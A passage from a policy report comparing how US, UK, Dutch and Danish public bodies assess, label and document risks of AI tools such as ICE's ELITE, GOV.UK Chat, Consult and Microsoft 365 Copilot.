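The Department of Homeland Security relied more than HHS did on rebutting the presumption. Its January 2026 inventory listed 205 active uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department rated 51 high-impact and 108 not high-impact, and it presumed the other 46 were high-impact but decided they were not. Counting those 46 as high-impact would raise its high-impact share from 25% to 47%. Together with the 13 at HHS, they make up more than half of the 110 rebuttals in OMB's file, assuming neither count changed before OMB compiled it.

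One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used since June 2025. It uses generative AI to pull addresses from records such as warrants and criminal histories, for the officers who find and deport people. The department says ELITE is not high-impact because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format) and are not a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect anyone. ICE adds that officers review the data and make the decisions.

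HHS made the same argument for Horizons, but it is weaker here because OMB's definition covers actions as well as decisions. Officers may decide whom to arrest based on a warrant, but they use the address to decide which door to knock on. If the model picks up an old address, they may visit a family with no connection to the case. The department could reply that the address was already in its files and that an officer copying it by hand could make the same mistake. A test comparing the model with hand copying would settle that, and a high-impact rating would have required testing. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, called the entry "jarring to see".

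The department has used similar reasoning since the Biden administration. According to Just Security, it first presumed that all of its immigration uses were rights-impacting and then applied the test strictly. Just Security criticised it for exempting some tools because a human reviews their output. The department also exempted a language model that trains refugee officers. That exemption is easier to accept because the model does not handle anyone's case, although a badly trained officer can still make bad decisions.

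The department accepted the label for the résumé screening tool in the table above, which ICE began using in January 2026 to score candidates with OpenAI's GPT-4. That month, the department reported that the testing it should have done before deployment was still in progress, as were the impact assessment, the independent review and the monitoring plan. Mobile Fortify, a face and fingerprint matching app that is not generative, had been in use since May 2025, but ICE had not finished its impact assessment or set up a fail-safe or an appeals process for it.

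### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year from the publication of M-25-21 to put the seven safeguards in place for their high-impact uses or stop using them. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies in April what they had done. The main answers, and what the updated inventories showed, were:

| Agency | What it did | What was unfinished or unclear |
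| --- | --- | --- |
| VA | Filled in the safeguard answers for 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them | Its general assistants had no label, so the deadline did not apply to them |
| Labor | Rated its uses for the first time, one of them high-impact; said it had paused or ended any that fell short | Which uses it stopped |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring in progress, no independent review |
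| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot | No information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Changed a records system to not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not meet every requirement |
| Energy | Changed both of its deployed high-impact uses to not high-impact | Its reasons |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to stop any use | Its inventory has no risk ratings |
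| HHS, Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update and did not reply | Whether they met the deadline |

The Justice and Homeland Security departments account for 169 of the government's 445 high-impact uses of AI, or 38%. Neither had shown the public whether it had met OMB's deadline for safeguards. The safeguards may have been in place, but OMB had given the departments a year, and many of the requirements dated from 2024. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse because the department had known the deadline in advance.

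VA gave the fullest account. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told Military Times that the department continuously monitors its deployed high-impact uses and discontinues any that it cannot bring into compliance. VA withdrew or moved back four uses, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. But it does not explain why it retired particular systems, so readers of the inventory cannot tell whether a tool failed a test or was no longer wanted.

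HHS promised in its compliance plan to stop any high-impact tool that was not ready by 3 April, but it had almost nothing to stop because it had listed both of its high-impact uses as not yet deployed. The listing for one of them, iVeri-Fi, is doubtful because HHS also wrote that a contractor had been using it since 2024. HHS says it last reviewed its inventory page on 29 January 2026, more than two months before the deadline.

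The two uses Energy reclassified, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, were Copilot for Microsoft 365, a general assistant, and Copilot Studio, which lets staff build their own assistants. VA had never labelled its version of Copilot. Energy had labelled the Oak Ridge tools but removed the label in the month when keeping it would have meant completing all the safeguards. It may reasonably have concluded that office tools at a research laboratory did not belong in the category. It had set up a working group and a checklist to decide such questions, but it did not reply when FedScoop asked.

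Agencies could also have asked their chief AI officers for waivers, but hardly any did. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reviewed 20 compliance plans, none of which reported an approved waiver. VA, Labor and two smaller agencies stated that they had found no use that needed one. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, which is separate from the department's own records, also listed no waivers or high-impact determinations as of November 2025.

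After the deadline, FedScoop found one waiver in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review and reported the waiver to OMB. But the department had rated the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. The department may have changed the rating after granting the waiver, or the laboratory may have applied the safeguards voluntarily and then found one of them impractical.

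Anex-Ries expects more waivers as agencies gain experience. A waiver lifts only particular safeguards, whereas reclassifying a use as not high-impact frees the agency from all seven.

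## United Kingdom: public records for government chat and summarising tools

Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, British departments publish several pages on a tool, covering its model, its risks and the checks it went through. They do not rate the tool, whereas American agencies label each use in their inventories and mostly leave out their reasons. Someone has usually approved a British tool before the department publishes its record, and readers have to judge from the record whether that person had good grounds.

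### Which tools need a record

The government launched the standard in November 2021 and made it mandatory for departments in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out the detailed rules, which bind departments and their public-facing bodies. Councils and police forces can publish records voluntarily.

A tool needs a record if it deals directly with the public or has a significant influence on a decision that affects people. A tool that "meaningfully assists" the decision has enough influence to count, so a department cannot leave it out even if an official makes the final decision. This is much wider than the American test of whether a tool's output is a principal basis for the decision. One of the government's examples is a language model that summarises submissions from the public for officials who then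 decide. The Home Office's asylum summariser closely resembles this example. The duty begins when a tool reaches its pilot phase, and a department that withdraws a tool must mark its record "Retired".

Models that inform broad policy, such as forecasts of demand for a service, normally need no record. Neither does ad hoc use of a general assistant, for instance when a civil servant has Copilot summarise an internal meeting.

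A department decides what to withhold by imagining that someone has requested a complete record of the tool under the Freedom of Information Act. It publishes what it would release and removes or blurs the rest. It publishes nothing only if it would refuse to confirm that the tool exists, which the government expects to be rare. The government also warns departments not to stretch the exemption for commercial secrets. But the department makes these judgments itself, whereas someone whose real request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner.

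### What departments write, and when

The form starts with a short description for the general public. In the longer part, the department explains what the tool replaced, which alternatives it considered, how people review the output, what training they get and how anyone can appeal. It then answers technical questions about the model, its version, performance and data. Finally, it lists the impact assessments it has completed and the main risks, with a mitigation for each.

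Agencies are not asked to give a score, and a tool does not have to meet any threshold. Visitors to the *Algorithmic transparency records* repository can filter by organisation, function, phase or region, but not by risk.

The guidance for people who fill in the form, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), puts the writing time at three to five hours once the team has the information, much of which comes from existing assessments and suppliers. Lawyers, data ethics staff, press officers and senior leaders may then have to clear the text before the Government Digital Service (GDS) uploads it. They are approving only the record's publication, so a weak answer about accuracy can embarrass the department but does not stop the tool. In May 2025 GDS reworked the form to suit models that departments buy ready-trained, as it explained in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording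 Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

### Four records

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes GDS, published three of the records below: *GOV.UK Chat*, *Redbox* and *Consult*. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) published the fourth, also titled *Redbox*.

| Tool and date of record | Model and version | Risks named | Test results given | Checks named but not published |
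| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GOV.UK Chat, October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, with its exact ID | Jailbreaking; inaccurate answers | Methods, no figures | DPIA, security review, IT health check |
| Redbox (DSIT), April 2025 | Five models, Gemini without a version | Staff using it as a search engine; untrained staff | "Passed testing", no figures | DPIA, penetration test, full risk register |
| Redbox (DBT), October 2025 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Inaccurate or biased output; over-reliance; privacy and security | The supplier's benchmark scores | DPIAs, risk and security documents |
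| Consult, May 2025 | GPT-4o, without a model version | Bias; opacity; specialist language; legal concerns | Comparison with human coders | DPIA |

**GOV.UK Chat** is the only one of the four that the public uses. It answers questions in the government's app, using about 100,000 pages of official guidance. The team tested it on prepared questions with ideal answers, had another model grade the output, and checked some answers by hand. DSIT concludes that Chat is "beating industry standards" but does not name a standard or give an accuracy rate. DSIT is more open about jailbreaking, where a user tricks the system into producing output outside its purpose. Tests with the AI Security Institute, a government body, found the tool resilient, but nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

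In the human review section of its record, DSIT says that users see links to the source pages and are encouraged to check them. The reviewer is therefore the person who asked the question, often because they did not know the rules. The links help careful users, but they don't provide a check by someone who would recognise a wrong answer.

The record does not list privacy as a risk, although DSIT built a filter to protect it. The filter rejects questions that contain patterns such as an email address, phone number or card number, but it cannot detect a sentence about the user's illness or debts. DSIT keeps the questions for 12 months. The record describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users and lists no update since October 2025. By May 2026, according to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, the service was storing conversation histories so that signed-in users could return to them.

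**Redbox** was a general assistant for civil servants, who could upload documents and choose which model to use. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team of government engineers, built it and published the code. DSIT names two risks from a longer register that it did not publish. To address the risk from untrained staff, it cited a training programme "being planned", when 2,000 people already used the tool and about 150 more were joining each week. Canada's questionnaire also gives credit for planned safeguards, but readers can see how many points those safeguards received.

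Redbox's terms barred staff from uploading personal data. DSIT also states that nobody, including administrators, could access what staff had entered, which would have made the ban impossible to enforce. That statement is not fully consistent with the team's report, in the same record, that it had "seen" grant evaluations, invoices and extracts from Zendesk, a customer-service system whose records usually include names and contact details.

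DBT developed its own version of Redbox from the same code. In the public record, DBT answers the question about performance by quoting Anthropic's scores for the underlying model, such as 92.3% on school maths problems. Those scores are weak evidence of whether the tool finds the right clause in a trade document. DBT describes its own tests only in general terms and planned to add a proper evaluation framework later. The record was already out of date when DBT published it in October 2025, because it gave user numbers from February and described a trial due to end on 31 March 2025.

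### Consult against human coders

Consult sorts free-text answers to public consultations, in which a department invites comments on a proposal and has to analyse the replies. A model reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, then assigns each answer to the themes that fit. Officials can edit the list and correct the assignments.

DSIT includes a test from November 2024 in this record. Two policy advisers each coded 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior colleague supplied the answers that counted as correct. Consult matched the senior colleague's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the advisers. DSIT concludes that one adviser beat the AI and the other did about as well, but even the weaker adviser scored eight points higher. The advisers agreed with each other on only 62% of answers, so "correct" here means one experienced person's opinion.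 They also made procedural mistakes, such as skipping an answer, about 2.4% of the time, while Consult made none.

A second evaluation is public in full, but DSIT left it out of the record. In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested Consult on a live consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The consultation drew replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. The evaluators worked for i.AI, which built Consult.

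Four Scottish officials revised the themes over several rounds. Six officials then divided up the answers, about 5,500 in total, based on the published percentages. For each answer, an official saw the themes Consult had already selected and changed any they disagreed with.

The evaluators scored each answer with a measure called F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer kept, and recall is the share of the reviewer's final themes that Consult had found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

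F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If Consult assigned themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer added C, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. The average F1 over all the answers was 0.76. Reviewers changed nothing in 60% of cases, and the median check took 23 seconds.

Makinson and colleagues compare the 0.76 with a score of 0.81 between two human coders in an earlier evaluation. However, the Scottish reviewers started from Consult's answers, while the earlier coders apparently started from scratch. The 0.76 depends on how much the reviewers chose to correct, and some probably left ticks in place that they would not have made themselves. It is therefore likely to be higher than the agreement a blind comparison would find. The evaluators planned to have two people review each answer in future.

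Reviewers mostly corrected omissions, adding a theme 1,671 times and removing one 763 times. Consult also often missed responses that its list of themes didn't cover, using the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. When reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given" about a third of the time, so Consult had apparently recorded no reason where an official could find one. Some of the reviewers' 793 uses were mistakes, and the reviewers later felt that an earlier, longer list of themes would have covered most of them.

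The evaluators argue that individual errors matter less than the ranking of themes, because policy makers look at which concerns come up most. They found "negligible impact" on the rankings. Their own illustration, the second question, is less comforting:

| Theme | Consult's count | Reviewers' count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 318 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 142 |

The three most common themes are the same in both columns, but the top theme differs. Consult ranked A first by 41 mentions, while the reviewers ranked B first by 79. In four of the six questions, one theme's rank differed by four or five places between Consult and the reviewers.

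These results support using Consult as a first sort that officials then check. They give weaker support for dropping the check. In May 2025 the government said it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response, though they would still review the themes and look through the sorted answers on a dashboard. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* reported that the tool had since processed more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in two hours. At the Scottish median, checking that many would take about 320 hours, or roughly nine weeks for one person. Longer answers would take more time, but this is still little work for a safeguard that DSIT relies on in its record. One of the four risks DSIT lists is the legal concern that officials must properly read and consider every response, which it mitigates by continuing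 to work with lawyers.

The record was already out of date when DSIT published it, because it lists Consult as pre-deployment, with a few test users, two months after the Scottish evaluation. It also gives the version of the connection to Microsoft's servers in the field for the model version. In September 2026 the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reported that the tool was being tested on a small number of live consultations, with a wider launch planned for 2027. Nesta, an innovation charity, has used Consult to pilot a label for the social effects of public-sector AI.

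### Minute and Copilot

Minute, also from i.AI, transcribes meetings and drafts the minutes. The repository does not appear to hold a record for it, although i.AI has deployed it to 22 councils and to ministers' private offices. This is defensible, because councils are outside the mandate and notes of internal meetings are outside the scope. But i.AI also promotes Minute for frontline work such as social care, and a summary of a social worker's visit that goes into a family's file would be much closer to the tools that the government wants on record. NDX's *Minute*, a demonstration version, shows that the original depends on Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Azure services. Minute's code is public, but it does not show which risks the team accepted or why.

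Departments' published evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot mostly concern productivity. The Department for Work and Pensions gave it to 3,549 staff for a trial that ended in March 2025 (DWP 2026). Markson's *Copilot trial* reports that users saved 19 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran a three-month trial with 1,000 licences and found time savings but no evidence of higher productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot*. Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* reported that HMRC, the tax authority, had bought 32,000 licences and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026.

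These licences need no record as long as staff keep to ordinary office use. In its *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, lists analysing public consultation responses among its uses of the tool. If the ICO had used a dedicated tool for that, the work would match one of the government's examples of what needs a record. The chat assistants at the US Department of Veterans Affairs fell into the same gap between general and dedicated tools.

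The retirement of Redbox widened the gap. In January 2024 Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that the government would consider a record for Redbox once it had evaluated the pilot (answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament). DSIT did publish one, though it probably did not have to. The Incubator for AI (i.AI) retired its version in December 2025, citing the spread of Copilot and Gemini, and DBT renamed its own DBT Assist (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). More than 6,000 people had used Redbox, which had a public record, but its replacements do not need one. DSIT does not appear to have changed the phase on the old record from "Beta/Pilot" to "Retired".

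### Who approves a tool

The government published its newest guidance on this, the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, after all four records. Under the toolkit, an AI governance officer should lead a team that includes engineers, lawyers, security staff and people who know the work. For each risk, the team chooses whether to avoid it, limit it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. Senior leaders set the risk appetite, ideally with the departmental board's approval. The toolkit builds on the AI Playbook, the government's general guide from 2025, which calls for a documented route for review and escalation, such as an AI review board. Neither document gives one official the final decision for all of government, so each department has its own arrangement.

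The records identify some of the people and teams that reviewed these tools. A technical design authority inside i.AI and DSIT's architecture board evaluated Redbox, and the department's data protection officer signed off the DPIA. In DBT, the data protection and cyber security teams gave approval after an internal risk process and a technical design review. DBT refers to several of the documents only by unexplained abbreviations, such as "SIRF" and "DAP". Judging by their titles, the reviewers specialise in system design, security and personal data. None is clearly responsible for asking how often a summary may be wrong before staff should stop relying on it.

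Each record also names a senior responsible owner. The guidance recommends choosing someone accountable for how the tool is used, not just for its technical delivery. DSIT named its head of AI engineering for Redbox and the director of i.AI for Consult, so both owners came from the side that built the tool.

GDS encourages departments to keep a central log of their AI risks and to share it with GDS and DSIT. This log would be more useful to outsiders than most published risk sections, but the toolkit provides for sharing it only within government.

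### How complete the repository is

In Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (March 2024), a group of campaigners called the voluntary approach ineffective and asked for a legal duty. Whittaker's *How is AI being used in UK government?* reports that the technology secretary conceded late that year that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough. The government kept the standard as policy, without making it law, and publication sped up. GDS counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. By spring 2026 there were 125, according to the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*.

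Later counts differ. An independent project, Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, collected 136 records from 73 bodies in August 2026. GOV.UK's index page, *Document type*, listed 155 in both June and late November. Either few new records appeared in those months or the index is not kept up to date.

These figures don't show which records are missing, because nobody has published a list of the tools that should have one. The government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March that year, and it met the target. But the target excluded the departments' public bodies, and each department identified its own tools. A department that overlooked a tool, or decided that the tool's influence was not significant, could leave it without a record and still meet the target.

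The Home Office says its asylum summariser has no public record because the tool started early, but the scope policy covers any tool a department is currently using, with no exemption for older ones. The Home Office may have treated its 2024 trials as no longer in use when it listed its tools, because they had finished. That reason stopped applying in April 2026, when the tool went live.

Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported that Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told a parliamentary committee in May 2026 that the mandatory rollout was continuing. A month later the government's advisory panel on responsible AI spent much of its meeting on transparency and the role of the standard, according to GDS (2026). Current guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, requires departments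 to publish a record or show how they plan to publish one, so a department can meet the commitment for a time with a plan.

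## Netherlands and Denmark: Microsoft 365 Copilot under data protection law

A British department can give its staff Microsoft 365 Copilot for ordinary office work without publishing a transparency record, and Canada's notice on Copilot covers only a simpler chat tool. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and it can search the user's emails, chats, calendar and any shared file the user can open. Many of those files contain personal data, so European data protection law applies, and a public body has to consider how using Copilot might affect the people described in them.

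In December 2024 a Dutch government team found four high risks and advised that agencies could not yet use Copilot lawfully. In February 2026 two Danish agencies rated the remaining risk as low to medium and approved Copilot, including for drafting decisions on citizens' cases.

### What a DPIA must contain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. European regulators have published criteria for recognising such cases, and a project that meets two of them normally needs a DPIA. Datatilsynet, the Danish regulator, always requires one when a project uses new technology and meets at least one other criterion. Article 35 requires the organisation to describe the processing, the risks and the safeguards, and to assess whether the processing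 is necessary and proportionate to its purposes.

In a 2022 ruling on Chromebooks, Datatilsynet held that an organisation must show that its data processing is lawful when everything goes to plan, and must also consider what might go wrong, such as staff collecting more data than they need.

The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, is responsible for the DPIA. It must ask its data protection officer for advice but does not need the officer's approval. Suppliers sometimes help write the assessment. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) is a template that public bodies can use to assess Copilot, and it broadly follows a sample from the Irish regulator. The template saves work, but Microsoft has the most to gain from a favourable result.

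If the risk is still high after the planned measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before it starts the processing. The regulator can advise changes or prohibit it. The controller can also drop the plan or reduce the risk with further measures.

### How likelihood and severity make a rating

The GDPR does not prescribe a scale. The Danish agencies used one from Datatilsynet's template, which they reproduce in their 245-page assessment, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026). The agencies are Økonomistyrelsen, which manages the state's finances and purchasing, and Statens It, which runs computer systems for most ministries.

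| Score | Likelihood | Severity for the person concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Expected: it happened here in the past 12 months, or happens regularly elsewhere | Devastating: effects that are hard or impossible to overcome, such as losing the ability to work |
| 3 | Likely: it happened here longer ago, or the press reports it every year | Very serious: effects that take considerable effort to overcome, such as financial loss |
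| 2 | Less likely: the agency does not expect it, but other organisations have seen it | Less serious: inconvenience that takes some effort to overcome, such as extra costs or stress |
| 1 | Unlikely: almost out of the question | Negligible: irritation, or time spent re-entering data |

Nearly all the agencies' ratings match the product of the likelihood and severity scores, where 1 and 2 are low, 3 and 4 are medium, and 6 or more is high. An event with very serious effects scores 9 if it is "likely", 6 if it is "less likely" and 3 if it is "unlikely". Whether such a risk remains high after safeguards therefore depends on whether the event is then rated "less likely" or "unlikely".

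### Four high risks in the Netherlands

SLM Rijk is the team in the Dutch justice ministry that deals with Microsoft, Google and Amazon on the government's behalf. It commissioned a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Copilot from the consultancy Privacy Company and reported the result to agencies in a three-page memo, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024). The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst (IBD), the national information security service for municipalities, explained the findings in *IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot*.

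One high risk was that employees could not properly see the data Microsoft held about their use of Copilot. European law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, but Microsoft's answers to access requests were incomplete and hard to understand. An organisation that wanted easy access to the data had to buy an expensive licence.

A related risk was that Microsoft had not published exactly which types of personal data it collected about the use of its online services. It classes all this diagnostic data, including telemetry (the reports that software automatically sends to its maker), as Required Service Data, and collects it whatever privacy settings the customer chooses. The assessors could not tell whether Microsoft kept fragments of the prompts that employees typed.

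The assessors also objected to how long Microsoft could keep these records. Microsoft replaces names with codes, but someone might be able to link the codes back to people, and a longer record makes that easier. Formally, Microsoft could keep the data for as long as the user remained a customer, plus 180 days, which could be more than ten years for an employee who stays in one job.

The remaining high risk was that Copilot would produce wrong or incomplete information about people and that users would believe it. Microsoft puts a warning under every answer, but the assessors thought users would still be too likely to miss errors. They blamed the chatbot format, which encourages people to trust the answers, and wanted Microsoft to add "friction", meaning features that make users stop and check. Microsoft said the answers were becoming more reliable but did not share its measurements. It also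 had not explained whether its content filter, which blocks output it considers harmful, might remove legitimate material on subjects that are controversial elsewhere.

Three of the four high risks therefore concern Microsoft's records about the employees who use Copilot. Only the risk of wrong information directly affects the citizens in an agency's files.

A later version of the assessment, for education, describes the technical tests best. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* reports that Privacy Company intercepted the network traffic while using Copilot and found 208 types of telemetry event. Privacy Company also asked Copilot about international data transfers. Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, but all five cited the same source, one of ten articles in the organisation's own files.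 Anyone who opens the links can easily spot this error, but a reader who looks only at the titles would miss it.

### The advice, and a city that declined

SLM Rijk had repeatedly given Microsoft the chance to propose measures, and had suggested some itself. By 18 December 2024 Microsoft had made no concrete commitments, so SLM Rijk concluded that agencies could not yet use Copilot compliantly. It planned talks with Microsoft from January instead of calling for consultation with the regulator in its memo. It promised to reassess Copilot if the talks led to agreement.

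Existing pilots could continue if agencies kept them manageable. SLM Rijk said this could mean, for example, avoiding full production use, providing enough internal supervision and avoiding uses aimed at processing personal data. Agencies also had to exclude uses that the EU's AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk. SLM Rijk told agencies planning a later rollout to train staff and clean up file permissions, because Copilot can draw on whatever those permissions allow.

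SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, advised its members against using Copilot for the time being, according to the VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024). Cursor's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s Copilot* reported that Eindhoven University of Technology had already begun a pilot with 50 employees in May 2024, alongside twenty other institutions and under SURF's coordination. The institutions may have made their own assessments first, but the public assessment appeared seven months after the pilot began.

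For each high risk, the DPIA advised against using Copilot until Microsoft had acted. The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst, in its advice to municipalities, limited this to use "for processing personal data". It argued that the risk is low or absent when, for instance, an official has Copilot draft a text about an event for residents. It advised municipalities never to use Copilot with especially sensitive data, such as medical records, and to be extremely reluctant with other personal data.

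Copilot can find personal data the user did not ask about, so the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst also recommended withholding licences from employees whose accounts can open sensitive files. It noted that most municipalities had not labelled their sensitive documents, which can be done with Microsoft's tools but takes a lot of time.

SLM Rijk had also started a Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a Dutch method for examining effects on rights other than privacy. The AI Act did not require one for Copilot, but SLM Rijk wanted experience with the method. SLM Rijk stopped partway because the method did not suit a general-purpose system. It said it would look for other methods and for guidance from the European Commission and the national regulator. The December 2024 advice is therefore based only on the privacy assessment.

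Amsterdam decided not to start a proposed Copilot pilot. The association of Dutch municipalities reported this on 24 February 2025, correcting an earlier version that said the city had stopped a pilot. PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risks to Microsoft Copilot mapped out* (2025) pointed out that the city's response did not make clear what the pilot would have involved. Published refusals are rare, so this one is useful, but without a description of the pilot, readers cannot tell whether Amsterdam turned down something that SLM Rijk's conditions would have allowed.

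### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft answered SLM Rijk's concerns in a letter from Aleš Holeček, the chief technology officer of its division for office software and devices. The letter appears in Belghmidi's *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA* and sets a deadline of 4 April 2025 for every promise:

- **Retention:** keep personal data in diagnostic records for no more than 18 months, except for security or legal reasons.
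- **Access requests:** work with SLM Rijk on a better format for the answers and provide a guide to reading them.
- **Transparency:** give SLM Rijk more detailed categories of the data, with their purposes, typical retention times and available controls.
- **Accuracy:** discuss an industry standard, investigate ways for customers to assess the output themselves, and provide "insights" into its responsible AI practices.

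SLM Rijk could check, at least in part, whether Microsoft had kept the first three promises. The accuracy promise commits Microsoft to talks and investigations, so Microsoft could have kept it in full without making any answer more accurate. Before the assessors had seen the results, Microsoft also wrote that it understood SLM Rijk would amend the DPIA to show that its concerns "have been addressed".

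### What changed by September 2025 and May 2026

In September 2025 Privacy Company updated the DPIA for SURF and found two medium and nine low risks (*Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education*, 2025). The update covers only the paid education licence, which lets Copilot read an institution's internal documents.

| High risk in December 2024 | Rating in September 2025 | Main reason for the change |
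| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete answers to access requests | Low | Evidence: Microsoft explained its answers |
| Undocumented usage data | Low | Evidence: Microsoft published more documentation |
| Long storage of usage data | Medium | Microsoft's policy: a limit of 18 months |
| Wrong or incomplete personal data in answers | Medium | Judgement: mostly credit for announced improvements |

Some fields in Microsoft's answers to access requests had been empty. Microsoft explained that it did not collect data for those fields, PPC Land reported. If so, at least part of the problem was a missing explanation, which Microsoft could provide without changing Copilot.

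Microsoft published more documentation about its Required Service Data. This directly addresses the original risk that organisations could not tell their staff what Microsoft collected.

The 18-month storage limit is a large improvement on a possible ten years, but the assessors still considered it excessive. Microsoft said it might need the data throughout that period for the purposes agreed with its customers. Customers can shorten the period by deleting a user's account, but this is hardly practical while the user still works for them.

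The case for a lower rating is weakest for accuracy. Microsoft had promised interface changes that would encourage users to check answers, but it had not yet introduced them and kept the details confidential. It had added a filter for "workplace harms" but published only four sentences about its purpose. Customers could not switch off or adjust the filters.

Privacy Company acknowledged these limits, writing that Microsoft had "taken or announced" measures and that both medium ratings could return to high if Microsoft did too little. The low ratings also depended on institutions taking the recommended measures, including blocking Copilot's access to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. SURF asked institutions to send it copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data, which could eventually supply some of the evidence on accuracy that Microsoft had not provided. SURF no longer advised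 against Copilot altogether, but urged institutions to use it with restraint and to decide on each kind of use separately.

SURF planned to evaluate Copilot again after six months, once Microsoft had made the improvements it had announced. On 27 May 2026, Microsoft announced the result in Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026). According to Microsoft, SLM Rijk and SURF had left their recommendation unchanged, and accuracy and the 18-month retention period were still medium risks. Microsoft presented this as confirmation that the public sector can use Copilot responsibly, but did not mention whether it had made the promised changes to the interface. Its main argument on accuracy was that Copilot supports users, who must review the output.

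### The Danish assessment

Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It wrote their DPIA as a common basis for Danish state bodies. Statens It serves about 42,000 users, but each authority decides for itself whether to adopt Copilot. An authority that adopts it must add its own circumstances to the assessment and consult its own data protection officer. Økonomistyrelsen's executive board approved the DPIA, allowing processing to begin if the authority puts the listed safeguards in place.

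The assessment covers three use cases:

1. Internal work that does not concern an individual's case, such as summarising a report or drafting a speech or tender documents.
2. A support chat in which employees ask about rules on holidays, accounting or collective agreements.
3. Casework about citizens, including draft letters and draft decisions.

The DPIA does not cover decisions made by Copilot alone, profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone), or a chat that citizens use themselves. The agencies also excluded genetic and biometric data, criminal cases and asylum cases, among others. A Danish authority could not rely on this DPIA for a tool like the Home Office's asylum summariser.

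The agencies rated eleven risks before and after safeguards. A dash means that they discussed the risk but gave no overall rating for that use.

| Risk | Internal work | Support chat | Citizens' cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Nobody is responsible for Copilot's risks | Medium → low | High → medium | High → medium |
| 2. Staff use it for unapproved purposes | Low → low | High → medium | High → medium |
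| 3. Staff misuse it because they do not know its limits | Low → low | High → medium | High → medium |
| 4. False answers lead to wrong decisions or advice | – | High → medium | High → medium |
| 5. Bias leads to unfair treatment | No risk | High → medium | High → medium |
| 6. Staff check the output but trust it over their own judgement | Medium → low | High → medium | High → medium |
| 7. Staff pass on the output without a real check | Does not apply | Does not apply | High → medium |
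| 8. Microsoft trains its models on the data | Low, accepted | Medium, accepted | Medium, accepted |
| 9. Staff use it for profiling | – | High → low | High → medium |
| 10. Microsoft changes its terms or functions | Medium → low | High → medium | High → medium |
| 11. Web search sends personal data to Microsoft | Medium → medium | Medium → low | High → medium |

Two ratings are inconsistent with the others. For internal work, the agencies rated risk 2 low before safeguards, although they rated other risks with the same likelihood and severity medium. In the support chat, they rated profiling high and web search medium, although both had the same pair of scores. Neither inconsistency changes the final result.

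For citizens' cases, ten of the eleven risks start high and all eleven end at medium. For each of the ten, the agencies left the severity at "very serious" and lowered the likelihood to "unlikely", which means "almost out of the question". If they had lowered any of the ten only to "less likely", that risk would have stayed high, and the authorities would probably have had to consult Datatilsynet. The conclusion that no consultation is necessary therefore depends on all ten likelihood judgements.

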